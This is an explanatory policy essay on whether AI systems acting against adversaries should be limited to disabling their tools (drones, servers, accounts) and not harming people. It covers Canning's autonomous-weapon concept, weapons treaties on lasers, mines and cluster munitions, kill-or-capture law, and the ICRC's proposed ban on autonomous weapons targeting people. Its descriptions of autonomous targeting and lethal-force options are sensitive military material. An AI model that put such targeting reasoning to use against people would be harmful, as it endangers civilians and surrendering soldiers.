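# Disabling an adversary's tools or harming the adversary: what AI systems should be allowed to aim at

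## What does it mean to aim at an adversary's tools and not at the adversary?

AI systems now act against adversaries with little human involvement at the moment of action. Software blocks intruders' traffic on computer networks, guides interceptors towards hostile drones, and removes posts and accounts from online platforms. One proposed rule, a denial-only limit, would allow AI systems to aim only at an adversary's tools, whatever humans separately decide to do about the adversary. A US Navy engineer worked out a version of this rule for weapons in 2006, and a related idea has since come up in international talks on autonomous weapons.

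The choice the rule governs differs by field. An army under attack from small drones can jam the radio link that steers them, or find and strike the pilot. A company under cyberattack can cut off the server the attack comes from, or break into the attacker's own systems and wreck them. A platform that finds a violent threat can remove the post, or report its author to the police.

Russia's military targets both Ukrainian drones and the people who operate them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes Rubicon, an elite Russian drone organisation whose detachments typically attack Ukrainian drone teams and supply lines behind the front. They also use radar and electronic-warfare teams against the drones themselves. According to RFE/RL, Rubicon's radio reconnaissance helps it locate both drones and their operators, so the same sensors can be used to target either.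 A Ukrainian operator in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) explained that the military reason for hunting pilots is that, unlike drones, trained pilots are not easy to replace.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned the account after human review but did not refer the user to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that Canadian police allege the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning at the time. OpenAI later discovered that the person had used a second account, and under its revised criteria it would now refer the first account to the police.

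Capability denial means acting to take away an adversary's means of doing something, such as a drone, a server or an account. Harm to the adversary means injury, death or a penalty imposed on the person or group, beyond the loss of the tool. The denial-only limit allows an AI system to aim at capability denial but not at harm to the adversary. The limit applies only to the AI system, so an officer may still order a strike on a drone pilot, and a moderator may still call the police. OpenAI's procedure in 2025 would have complied because the software only flagged the account and people made the decision. It would still have complied if those people had made a referral.

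### Aim, effect and purpose

People debating the limit often confuse what a system aims at with what it foreseeably causes and what its operators ultimately want. A missile that homes on an enemy radar aims at the radar, but it will probably also kill the crew working beside it. Its operators want their aircraft to get through and, beyond that, to win the war. The denial-only limit restricts only what the missile aims at. The crew's deaths are a collateral effect, meaning damage to people or things that were not the target, so any protection for the crew has to come from another rule.

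Rubicon's pilot-hunting teams, by contrast, aim at people in order to keep drones out of the air. An operation meant to deny capability can therefore still violate the limit. Capability denial excludes people as targets, even where a person is the part of the capability that is hardest to replace. Strategists use "denial" much more broadly. In *Beyond deterrence*, Zilincik and Sweijs (2023) define it as a strategy for frustrating an adversary's military power. One form is "capability elimination", which removes the means of attack in advance. Their examples include Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear facilities. But they also allow a denial strategy to include attrition and annihilation, both of which involve killing soldiers.

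The word "aim" is also difficult to apply to software. Nobody can question a machine about its intentions, so its aim has to mean something that engineers can write down and inspect. That might be the classes of object on its target list, the outcome its training rewarded, or its target profile, which is the generalised pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike.

In hard cases, it helps to ask what the system would do if the person walked away from the tool. A system that destroys an abandoned gun and ignores the fleeing gunner is aiming at the gun. If it follows the gunner, it is aiming at a person, even if its makers sell it as a counter-artillery system.

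### A ladder of actions

Actions against an adversary form a rough ladder of five rungs. The denial-only limit falls between the third and the fourth.

| Rung | Drones | Cyber defence | Content enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block** one use of the tool | Jam the radio link | Drop the attacker's traffic at the firewall | Stop a post at upload |
| **Disable** the tool, perhaps only for a time | Take control of the drone and land it | Suspend the server that the attack comes from | Suspend the account |
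| **Destroy** the tool | Shoot the drone down | Wipe the server that the attack comes from | Delete the account for good |
| **Penalise** the person or group | Prosecute the pilot | Wreck systems that played no part in the attack | Report the author to the police |
| **Injure** | Strike the pilot | Sabotage machinery in order to hurt its operators | No ordinary equivalent |

The ladder ranks actions only by what they do to the adversary, so an action on the lowest rung can do more damage overall than one near the top. A jammed drone may fall on a crowd. A suspended server may also host a clinic's appointment system, which makes it a dual-use object, meaning one that serves both civilians and the adversary.

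Cyber defenders have their own list to compare with this one. Grant's *Detect, Deny, Degrade, Disrupt, Destroy, Deceive* takes the six verbs in its title from the literature on the "cyber kill chain", a model that divides an intrusion into successive steps. Deny, degrade, disrupt and destroy fit on the lower three rungs. Detect and deceive have no obvious place, because detection changes nothing for the intruder and deception works on the intruder's beliefs. None of the six is a penalty, so the list stops roughly where the denial-only limit would.

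How far a defender escalates is separate from where the defender acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on cyberspace operations explains that the US military conducts defensive operations, including active ones, both inside and outside its own networks. A defender can go no further than disabling an adversary's tools and still be working inside a machine that belongs to somebody else.

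The distinction between destroying and penalising is also less clear in cyber defence than the table suggests. Wiping a hard drive removes a tool if the drive runs the attack, but the same technical act penalises the attacker if the drive holds their payroll. So the limit must require both that the target is an object and that the adversary is using it for the act the defender wants to stop. A rule with only the first condition would let an AI system destroy all of an adversary's property and classify that as denial.

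Removing a post or closing an account does not physically hurt anybody, so harm online mostly means a penalty, such as an arrest, a fine, a police visit or the publication of someone's name. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports that OpenAI told a newspaper that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, but it attributes this argument to OpenAI itself. On that view, a referral harms the person even when no charge follows and the people who make it only want to protect possible victims. That seems right, and it puts referral on the "penalise" rung without making it wrong.

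Account bans are less clear. A ban that stops someone from posting threats takes away a tool. But if the same account also holds ten years of mail and a small business, a ban over one post takes away much that is unrelated to the threat, and the ban begins to look like a penalty.

### Canning's bow, arrow and archer

John Canning was a chief engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia. In *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* (2009), he recalled that the centre met with Navy and Defense Department lawyers in September 2003 to explore what it would take to produce armed machines that could decide for themselves when to fire. Such a machine is called an autonomous weapon system. Once activated, it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention.

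In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, Canning observed that the need to avoid accidental killing kept a human operator "welded" to every armed unmanned system, which would make a large force of them expensive and ineffective. Canning proposed limiting the machines' targets so that they could fire without an operator. Under the slogan "Let the machines target other machines", they would identify, target and destroy weapons on their own, but would not target the people using them. If commanders found it necessary to target a person, for example to disable a command structure, a human operator would take remote control, under the slogan "Let men target men". A "Dial-a-Level" setting would switch the system between the two modes.

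One chart in the presentation shows the valid targets under the law as Canning understood it, and another shows the valid targets for the autonomous machine. Together, the charts give four cases.

| What is a valid military objective? | What the law permits forces to target | What the autonomous system may target |
|---|---|---|
| Both the people and the object | Both | The object only |
| The object only | The object | The object |
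| The people only | The people | Nothing |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing |

The two columns differ in the first and third cases, and Canning presented the difference as a deliberate restriction that the law did not require. The presentation cites an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, as saying that forces could often target a person holding a gun, the gun, or both, with no legal difference between them. However, some treaties in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, distinguish weapons against objects from weapons against people, and Canning pointed to the much fiercer dispute over anti-personnel landmines than over anti-tank ones.

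Canning also wanted the machine to warn the enemy, by loudspeaker for instance, that it was about to attack the weapon, so that the holder could drop it and leave. The machine would use non-lethal devices to drive away anyone who stayed, and then destroy the weapon with lethal force, killing anyone still using it. This procedure applies the walk-away test, and it is the most attractive part of the concept. But it slightly breaks the rule of aiming only at the weapon, because one of the devices Canning listed, Active Denial, is a beam that must be pointed at people and heats their skin until the pain makes them move. Elsewhere in the presentation, Canning suggests that a machine under fire should "kill the source", without specifying whether the source is the gun or the gunner.

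Canning listed as precedents weapons that the US Navy and Army had already fielded: the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, the CAPTOR mine, the automatic mode of the Aegis air-defence system, the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile. He argued that each targets the bow or the arrow rather than the archer, but he conceded that "people may still die, but as a secondary consequence" of the attack on the weapon.

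Aiming only at an adversary's tools can still kill the people using them. Phalanx can shoot down a cruise missile with nobody aboard, but CAPTOR releases a homing torpedo at a submarine with a crew inside. The torpedo would attack an empty submarine just as readily, so it passes the test for aiming at a tool, even though the crew may drown. The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) raised the same problem with small arms. A robot allowed to destroy rifles without asking permission could fire at a rifle in somebody's hands, and the holder's death would count as collateral damage. Limiting targets to tools protects people most when the tool and its user are far apart, as with a drone or a server, and least when the user is holding the tool or sitting in it.

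### Denial and punishment

The word "denial" came into strategy separately, through Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), which tried to bring together two ideas that writers on military policy had kept apart. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes its central distinction, that deterrence works on the enemy's "intentions" while defence reduces the enemy's "capability". Snyder then divided deterrence into two kinds. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it fail, in his case with forces that could block a Soviet seizure of territory. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, in his case nuclear retaliation.

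Yamashita explains the trade-off between them with a formula from the political scientist Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to hold when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender responds, C and R are the cost and risk to the attacker of that response, and B is the attacker's gain if none comes. Suppose B is 100. If the attacker thinks a response 90 per cent likely, expected losses (C + R) of just over 11 are enough to deter. If the attacker thinks it only 10 per cent likely, they must exceed 900. Denial resembles the first case: the response is mild, but the attacker can count on it. A threat of nuclear punishment is closer to the second, because a defender who fears retaliation in turn may hesitate to carry it out. The formula is a simple model, and it leaves out everything about how people misjudge one another.

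Snyder's distinction between denial and punishment concerns how an act discourages an adversary, so it differs from the distinction between tools and people, which concerns what the act hits. Punishment can fall on objects. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, notes that the concept often includes retaliation against infrastructure and industry. Denial can also fall on people, as it does when Rubicon kills pilots. An AI system under a denial-only limit may not punish an adversary by attacking objects or pursue denial by attacking people. It can contribute to deterrence by denial through the tools it blocks or breaks, while any threat of punishment stays with humans. Snyder warned in 1959 that nobody could draw an "absolutely sharp distinction" between the two functions, and this applies to attacks on tools as well. Losing a fleet of drones denies an army its reconnaissance, but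 the financial loss can also serve as punishment.

Whether the limit is worth adopting depends on escalation, collateral effects, adaptation, and verification. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict in response to an act, and the case for the limit requires that adversaries react less fiercely to losing a machine than to losing a life. Collateral effects matter because a jammer or a takedown (the seizure or disabling of online infrastructure) can reach people who merely share a frequency or a server with the target. Adaptation matters because an adversary who loses only drones or accounts keeps the skill to use new ones. Verification is needed because a system like Rubicon's radio reconnaissance can find both a drone and its pilot, and outsiders need some way to tell which of the two it will attack.

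## Where does the law of war already separate weapons against objects from weapons against people?

Governments have drawn a line between weapons against people and weapons against objects several times since the nineteenth century. Canning relied on one example, the contrast between anti-personnel and anti-tank mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based organisation that promotes IHL, collects the precedents in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* to support its own proposal for autonomous weapons. They include rules on exploding bullets, blinding lasers, cluster munitions and landmines.

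In each case, the law restricts a weapon used against people but leaves a similar weapon used against objects lawful. Governments restricted these weapons because some injured soldiers more cruelly than war required and others harmed civilians as readily as soldiers. Neither reason implies that soldiers should not be targets, and all these treaties still allow armies to kill them by other means.

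### Exploding bullets and blinding lasers

The oldest case concerns an exploding bullet designed for use against objects. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, Russian military authorities invented a bullet in 1863 that exploded on contact with hard surfaces, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. In 1867 they modified it to explode on soft surfaces too, which meant it could explode inside a person. The Russian government did not want to use the new bullet or let a rival benefit from it, so it proposed an international ban. *Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) adds that the Russians also feared an expensive arms race.

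The states that met at St Petersburg in 1868 renounced, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grammes that was "either explosive or charged with fulminating or inflammable substances". Their reasons are in the preamble, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*. They reasoned that the only legitimate aim of war is "to weaken the military forces of the enemy" and that it is enough to "disable the greatest possible number of men", so weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go too far. The states accepted soldiers as targets and opposed only hurting them more than is needed to disable them.

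The declaration did not distinguish between people and objects. Russia had argued for a partial ban, but the conference chose a total one, with a weight limit that Trobec calls an arbitrary boundary between rifle and artillery ammunition. Explosive 12.7 mm machine-gun rounds and 20 mm cannon shells are now commonplace, although on a plain reading they violate the declaration.

A narrower rule has survived as customary law, which binds states even if they never signed a treaty. *Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) describes it as a ban on "the anti-personnel use of bullets which explode within the human body". A US Army legal memorandum quoted by Case Matrix Network, an online legal resource, contains a similar conclusion about bullets that explode on impact with a person. So if a round would explode inside a body, a gunner may fire it at a truck but not at the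 driver. This distinction between people and objects came from later military practice, as governments kept the part of the earlier ban that concerned bodies and abandoned the rest.

Blinding lasers are a clearer precedent, because the negotiators argued directly about how to separate lasers used against eyes from lasers used against equipment. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recounts that Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. States that opposed regulation argued that being blinded was better than being killed.

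By 1995, two portable laser weapons were close to production and sale, and each could attack equipment or eyesight with the same beam. The Chinese company Norinco advertised one in a leaflet as able to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers, especially anyone aiming through an optical sight, and to damage electronic sensors. The other, an American laser mounted on an M16 rifle, was officially meant to detect and jam optical systems, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away.

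States adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in October 1995. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with glasses or contact lenses. France understood "specifically" to mean exclusively, which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The United States said the word also covered weapons for which blinding was only one function. At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators adopted the American meaning, so the text covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

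Using lasers against sensors stayed lawful because armies already depended on lasers to measure distances and mark targets. Britain and the United States worried that a soldier who blinded someone by accident could face war crimes charges. Article 3 of the protocol (United Nations, 1995) therefore exempts blinding as "an incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment".

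Doswald-Beck identified a problem with this exemption. A beam aimed at an electronic camera may incidentally blind someone in its path. But a beam aimed at binoculars leaves them undamaged and blinds the person holding them. She argued that nobody could reasonably call this injury incidental, even though the laser was nominally aimed at equipment. When an attack on a tool works only by injuring its user, the user is the real target, and the same reasoning applies to a rifle in somebody's hands.

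The US Army ended its rifle-mounted laser programme in October 1995. The ICRC counts the laser and bullet bans among the most successful because states agreed to them before the weapons reached the battlefield. That timing is doubtful for bullets. Trobec notes that a British officer, Major Fosbery, had developed an exploding bullet that was used from 1863 to judge distances in mountains, and that he also recommended it against enemy soldiers. The laser ban did come first, but armies had never relied on the weapon it banned. The ban also allows them to develop and stockpile blinding lasers, as FAS, an organisation of American scientists, points out.

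### Cluster munitions and the "single target object"

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions over an area. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features, and is "designed to detect and engage a single target object". Legal commentators quoted by the ICRC take the word "object" to mean that the exemption is for anti-vehicle or anti-materiel weapons.

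The exemption allows, for example, Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions over the target area. Each scans the ground with infrared and radar sensors as it descends and fires a metal slug through the roof of an armoured vehicle if it detects one. The American CBU-105 bomb works similarly but releases forty smaller warheads, so it falls under the ban.

The treaty exempts weapons that search for vehicles because they avoid "indiscriminate area effects", such as fragments sprayed over a whole area, and do not leave hundreds of unexploded submunitions in the soil. Negotiators were not trying to save the vehicles' crews, who are the people most likely to die when such a weapon works properly. The convention is therefore good evidence that governments can define a weapon by the object it detects, but it gives little reason to think they want to spare enemy soldiers.

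### Landmines as the longest test

Landmines provide the best evidence of how this distinction has worked over decades of use. The ICRC classes mines set off by their victims as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Governments agreed to restrict mines in 1980 and strengthened the restrictions in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long some mines could remain active. Most governments then decided that these precautions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned those mines outright in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

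The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one that is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and will incapacitate, injure or kill people. The 1996 rules had used "primarily designed", but the negotiators dropped "primarily" so that governments could not keep a mine by giving it a second purpose. Mines designed to be set off by "a vehicle as opposed to a person" remained lawful. Armies considered them more useful than anti-personnel mines, and a mine that needs a vehicle's weight to explode is less dangerous to people on foot.

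However, governments still disagree about anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off. A typical pressure-operated mine needs a load of well over a hundred kilograms, but others have a tripwire or a tilt rod, a thin upright stick that detonates the mine when pushed over. A farmer walking through long grass can trigger either by accident. The ICRC, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) and many of the treaty's member states hold that such mines are anti-personnel mines, whatever their manufacturers call them. Other governments, including the United Kingdom, have held that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all.

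The disagreement is about whether "designed" refers to the maker's purpose or to what sets off the fuse. The second reading is also better for AI systems. A system whose target profile matches people as well as vehicles will attack people, even if its specification lists only vehicles.

Anti-handling devices are harder to reconcile with the line. These booby traps detonate a mine when somebody tries to lift or disarm it. The treaty allows armies to fit them to anti-vehicle mines because they protect those mines, even though the devices are weapons against people. It defines them as devices that activate when someone tries to "tamper with or otherwise intentionally disturb the mine". The negotiators added "intentionally" to exclude devices that an innocent touch could set off, but no fuse can detect intention. A child who picks up a mine may move it in the same way as an enemy engineer. An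 anti-handling device also fails the walk-away test, since it does nothing until a person touches the mine.

The ICBL's annual Landmine Monitor recorded 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths. Total casualties were about 10 per cent higher than the 6,279 the ICBL (2025) reported for 2024. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties in 2025, half of them children. The civilian share in 2024 was 90 per cent, according to UN News (2025).

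These totals combine anti-personnel mines, anti-vehicle mines and unexploded ordnance, so we can't tell from them how many people the lawful types of mine hurt. About half of the world's casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), and neither country belongs to the treaty. The ICRC credits the treaty with a vast decrease in victims since 1997. The ban probably does reduce casualties where governments accept it, although many of its members are at peace and would have few casualties anyway.

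Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would withdraw from the landmine ban treaty, and all five had left by early 2026. According to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, these were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history. All five states border Russia or are near it, and ABC News reports that they cited the "security situation in our region". UN Peacekeeping traces their concern to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, also because of the threat from Russia.

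Ukraine has instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the mine treaty, arguing that it can set aside certain obligations during an international armed conflict. The Landmine Monitor disputes this, and the treaty's text supports the Monitor. Under the withdrawal clause, a state that is at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the war ends. That clause would mean little if a state could suspend the treaty during the fighting instead. The Monitor has found that Ukraine uses anti-personnel mines, as does Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid them widely.

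The five states that withdrew could have laid anti-vehicle mines along their borders without leaving the treaty, so their departure indicates that they also wanted mines that work against soldiers on foot. This is a serious warning for anyone who proposes a denial-only limit for AI weapons, because governments may abandon it when they expect to fight a large army, which is when the limit is needed to restrain them. The withdrawals came where the threat of invasion is greatest, but most countries, 162 in all, remain bound by the mine ban, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined.

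### Must an army capture an enemy it does not need to kill?

The weapons treaties restrict particular devices. A separate question is whether an army that may lawfully attack a soldier must disable or capture the soldier when it can avoid killing them. If so, the law already contains something close to a preference for denial over harm.

On the traditional view, there is no such duty. Soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, whether or not they are dangerous at that moment, so an army may bomb them while they sleep. The main exception is that attacking people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, is a war crime. People are *hors de combat* if they have surrendered, are helpless from wounds or sickness, or are otherwise in the enemy's power.

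The ICRC challenged this view in 2009, in section IX of its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The guidance is mainly about when civilians lose their protection by joining in the fighting. Section IX covers how much force an army may use against these civilians and against enemy soldiers. The ICRC holds that the force "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose" in the circumstances, and that killing someone when there is manifestly no need for lethal force would defy basic notions of humanity.

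The ICRC gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who uses a phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. That person has probably become a lawful target. But if the opposing army firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest the person without additional risk, and then they should do so rather than kill them. The ICRC does not expect this rule to change much in large battles. It matters most where an army controls the territory, for instance under occupation.

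W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who had taken part in the ICRC's expert meetings, rejected section IX in a 2010 article subtitled *No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect*. Parks objected that governments had not asked the ICRC to write rules on the use of force against lawful targets, and that section IX applied police standards to the battlefield. Soldiers who have seconds to act, and cannot see whether an enemy is armed, cannot work through milder options first. Parks also attacked one of the section's main authorities, the ICRC jurist Jean Pictet, who had written that soldiers should capture an enemy rather than wound him, and wound him rather than kill him, where the military result would be the same. According to Parks, government experts had considered that idea in the 1970s and had not accepted it as law.

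Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, defended a limited version of the duty in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013). He relied on two rules in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. One bans methods of warfare that cause superfluous injury, and Goodman argued that killing is superfluous when it is manifestly unnecessary for putting a fighter out of action. The other protects people "in the power of" the enemy, which he interpreted to include some defenceless people whom the enemy has not yet physically seized. He also read the records of the 1970s meetings as support for Pictet's idea. His version of the duty would not require soldiers to accept extra danger to take a prisoner.

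Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former US Air Force lawyer, replied to Goodman in the same journal with *Wound, Capture, or Kill* (2013). He denied that current law imposes a general duty to use the least harmful means against enemy fighters. He argued that the drafters of the rules had already balanced military necessity against humanity, so lawyers could not apply necessity again as an extra restriction on each attack. But he accepted that an army may not kill someone who is effectively in its power, which covers part of what Goodman wanted to protect.

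Parks and Schmitt make the stronger argument about existing law. A duty that affected every attack on a soldier should be clearly visible in military manuals and the conduct of armies, but there is little evidence of it in either. Goodman's argument is stronger in the extreme case of a defenceless enemy whom soldiers could capture at no risk. Uncrewed weapons could make that case more common, since a drone can wait without endangering a pilot. However, a drone usually cannot take a prisoner, so waiting may let the enemy escape.

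### The stricter standard for police

Human rights law sets a much stricter standard for police, who may use lethal force against someone only because of what that person is doing, not because of the group they belong to. Under the United Nations *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990), officers may use firearms against people only for a few purposes, such as stopping an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are insufficient. They may shoot with intent to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

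Courts apply a similar test to the planning of an operation as well as to the final shot. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the killing of three Irish Republican Army members by British soldiers in Gibraltar. The court did not fault the soldiers for firing, since they honestly believed the three were about to detonate a bomb. It still found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had decided not to stop the suspects at the border.

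The difference matters for AI systems because the same tool can fall under either body of law. An army at war may kill an enemy drone pilot who is asleep in barracks. Police who find someone flying a drone over an airport must try to arrest them and may not shoot just to save equipment. The police standard is not stricter in every detail, though. Trobec notes that police forces commonly use expanding bullets, which an 1899 declaration bans in war.

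Police rules restrict the harm an officer may do to a person, whereas the weapons treaties mostly restrict what a weapon may be designed or used to strike. The treaties show that governments can make a distinction between people and objects legally binding, even in details such as how a mine is fused. But the distinction limits who is targeted more than who is hurt. It does not protect a tank crew attacked with a SMArt 155 shell, or the passengers of a bus that drives over an anti-vehicle mine.

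## Should autonomous weapons be barred from targeting people?

The ICRC uses the mine and laser treaties as models for a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. This comes close to a denial-only limit, but it would apply only to weapons that choose their own targets. A soldier could still choose an enemy and attack them with a remotely controlled drone.

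Governments have not agreed to bar autonomous weapons from targeting people. They have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose fourth protocol bans blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they again put off deciding whether to negotiate binding rules. Twelve days later, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, again argued for a ban on targeting people.

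### Judging a strike before knowing its target

The law of war binds people, not machines, so a person has to judge whether each attack is lawful. A gunner can look at a truck before firing at it, but the user of an autonomous weapon switches it on without knowing which target it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's position paper argues that the attack therefore begins at activation, since no human needs to decide anything after that. Several of the 1996 rules on mines similarly apply when a soldier lays the mine, long before it explodes. The user therefore has to be confident at activation that every strike the system might make will be lawful, throughout the area it covers and for as long as it runs.

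A person's legal status as a target can change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from wounds becomes protected at once. Civilians who join the fighting lose their protection only while they take part. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft.

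An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, and the ICRC doubts that any profile could capture these differences. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as a surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle and a soldier about to aim one may produce similar readings. If an army released a swarm that could not recognise surrender, it might kill everyone in an area, including people who had surrendered, and so break the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

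Objects such as missiles and warships change status much less than people do. An incoming missile cannot surrender, and a warship remains a military objective from one hour to the next. So the user's judgement when activating the weapon will probably still be correct when it strikes. The ICRC adds that armies already use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and ships, so its rule would preserve a common practice.

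The argument is much stronger against a drone that searches for a day than against one that searches for two minutes. The claim about target profiles is less secure than the claim about timing, since image-recognition software may well learn to recognise raised hands. But a system trained on thousands of battlefield images, though it might catch most of the surrenders that a simple profile misses, would be less predictable and might still fail in ways nobody can foresee. The ICRC would separately ban weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain.

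### Why a rule about objects is not enough

A ban on targeting people would still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a bridge, a hotel or a bus. Under international humanitarian law, an object becomes a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A hotel qualifies while troops sleep in it. A power station may qualify while it supplies a military base, even if it also supplies a hospital. These objects can stop being lawful targets as quickly as people can.

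The ICRC therefore wants a second rule, limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks and military radars. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The position paper adds that a system programmed to attack the utility trucks an army has borrowed could easily attack the same model full of fleeing civilians, whereas one programmed to detect an enemy submarine by its sound is less likely to attack a merchant ship.

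The working paper, submitted in August 2026, contains draft wording for both rules. The ban would cover developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase adapted from the Mine Ban Treaty. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons", such as a drone that homes in on a particular soldier's phone without detecting a body. The other rule would say that use "is restricted to military objectives by nature".

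The wording creates two problems. First, rifles are military by nature, so the treaty would need to say whether a machine may destroy one that someone is holding. Canning's concept ran into the same problem. Second, a shop-bought quadcopter that an army uses for reconnaissance is a civilian product in military use, so on a strict reading an autonomous interceptor could not attack it. Negotiators would have to treat any drone on a military mission as military by nature, or write an exception for drone defence.

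### The dignity argument

The ICRC's legal argument would weaken somewhat if machines became good at recognising surrender, but the argument from human dignity would not. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, called in *Targeting people* (2019) for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, it argues that AI systems should not be the primary basis for decisions over life and death, and that people have a right to refuse to let military systems process their personal data. On this view, a machine wrongs people when it turns them into a pattern of data and kills them because the pattern matches, even if they are lawful targets and the match is correct.

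Human Rights Watch argues that because a machine is not alive, it cannot grasp or respect "the true value of a human life" when it takes one. According to the *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, the most common reason people gave in a global survey for opposing autonomous weapons was that letting machines kill would cross a moral line.

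Some senior officials share this intuition. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes a 2023 appeal in which the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line. *Because We Take Our Values to War* recounts that General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, told a Senate committee in 2017, "I don't think it's reasonable for us to put robots in charge" of whether to take a human life.

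However, the dignity objection also applies to ordinary weapons. An artillery crew that shells a map square knows nothing about the individuals inside it, and a shell has no more understanding than a drone. Supporters of a ban can reply that the crew at least decided to kill whoever was there, while an autonomous weapon selects which people to kill. That difference is real, but it is not obvious that being selected by a machine is worse than dying in a barrage aimed at no one in particular. Anyone who relies on dignity alone must also accept that the ban should stand even if autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Dignity adds a reason for the ban, but the protection of civilians and surrendering soldiers is a firmer basis for it.

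### What the law requires and what a ban would cost

Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on military ethics, disputes the ICRC's account of distinction, the principle that attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objectives from civilians. He argues that the principle applies to the people who carry out an attack. Most weapons cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, but attackers can still comply by choosing carefully where and when to use them.

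Suppose no civilian has approached an enemy trench for months. A commander may lawfully shell it, even though a shell in flight cannot spare a soldier who climbs out with raised hands. An autonomous drone that searches the same trench for ten minutes seems no worse, and it may be better if it can recognise even some surrenders. If a commander confines the weapon to a small enough area and a short enough time, the legal assessment at activation becomes manageable, even when the targets are people.

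This objection refutes the claim that existing law already forbids every anti-personnel autonomous weapon, but it is weaker against the proposal for a new treaty. The ICRC describes its proposed rules as additional to existing IHL, and governments banned anti-personnel mines even though a careful army could sometimes have used them lawfully. A ban can be justified if most armies would not limit themselves to uses like the ten-minute trench. The working paper also warns that police forces, armed groups and terrorists could acquire weapons that target people, and no commander's careful planning would restrain them.

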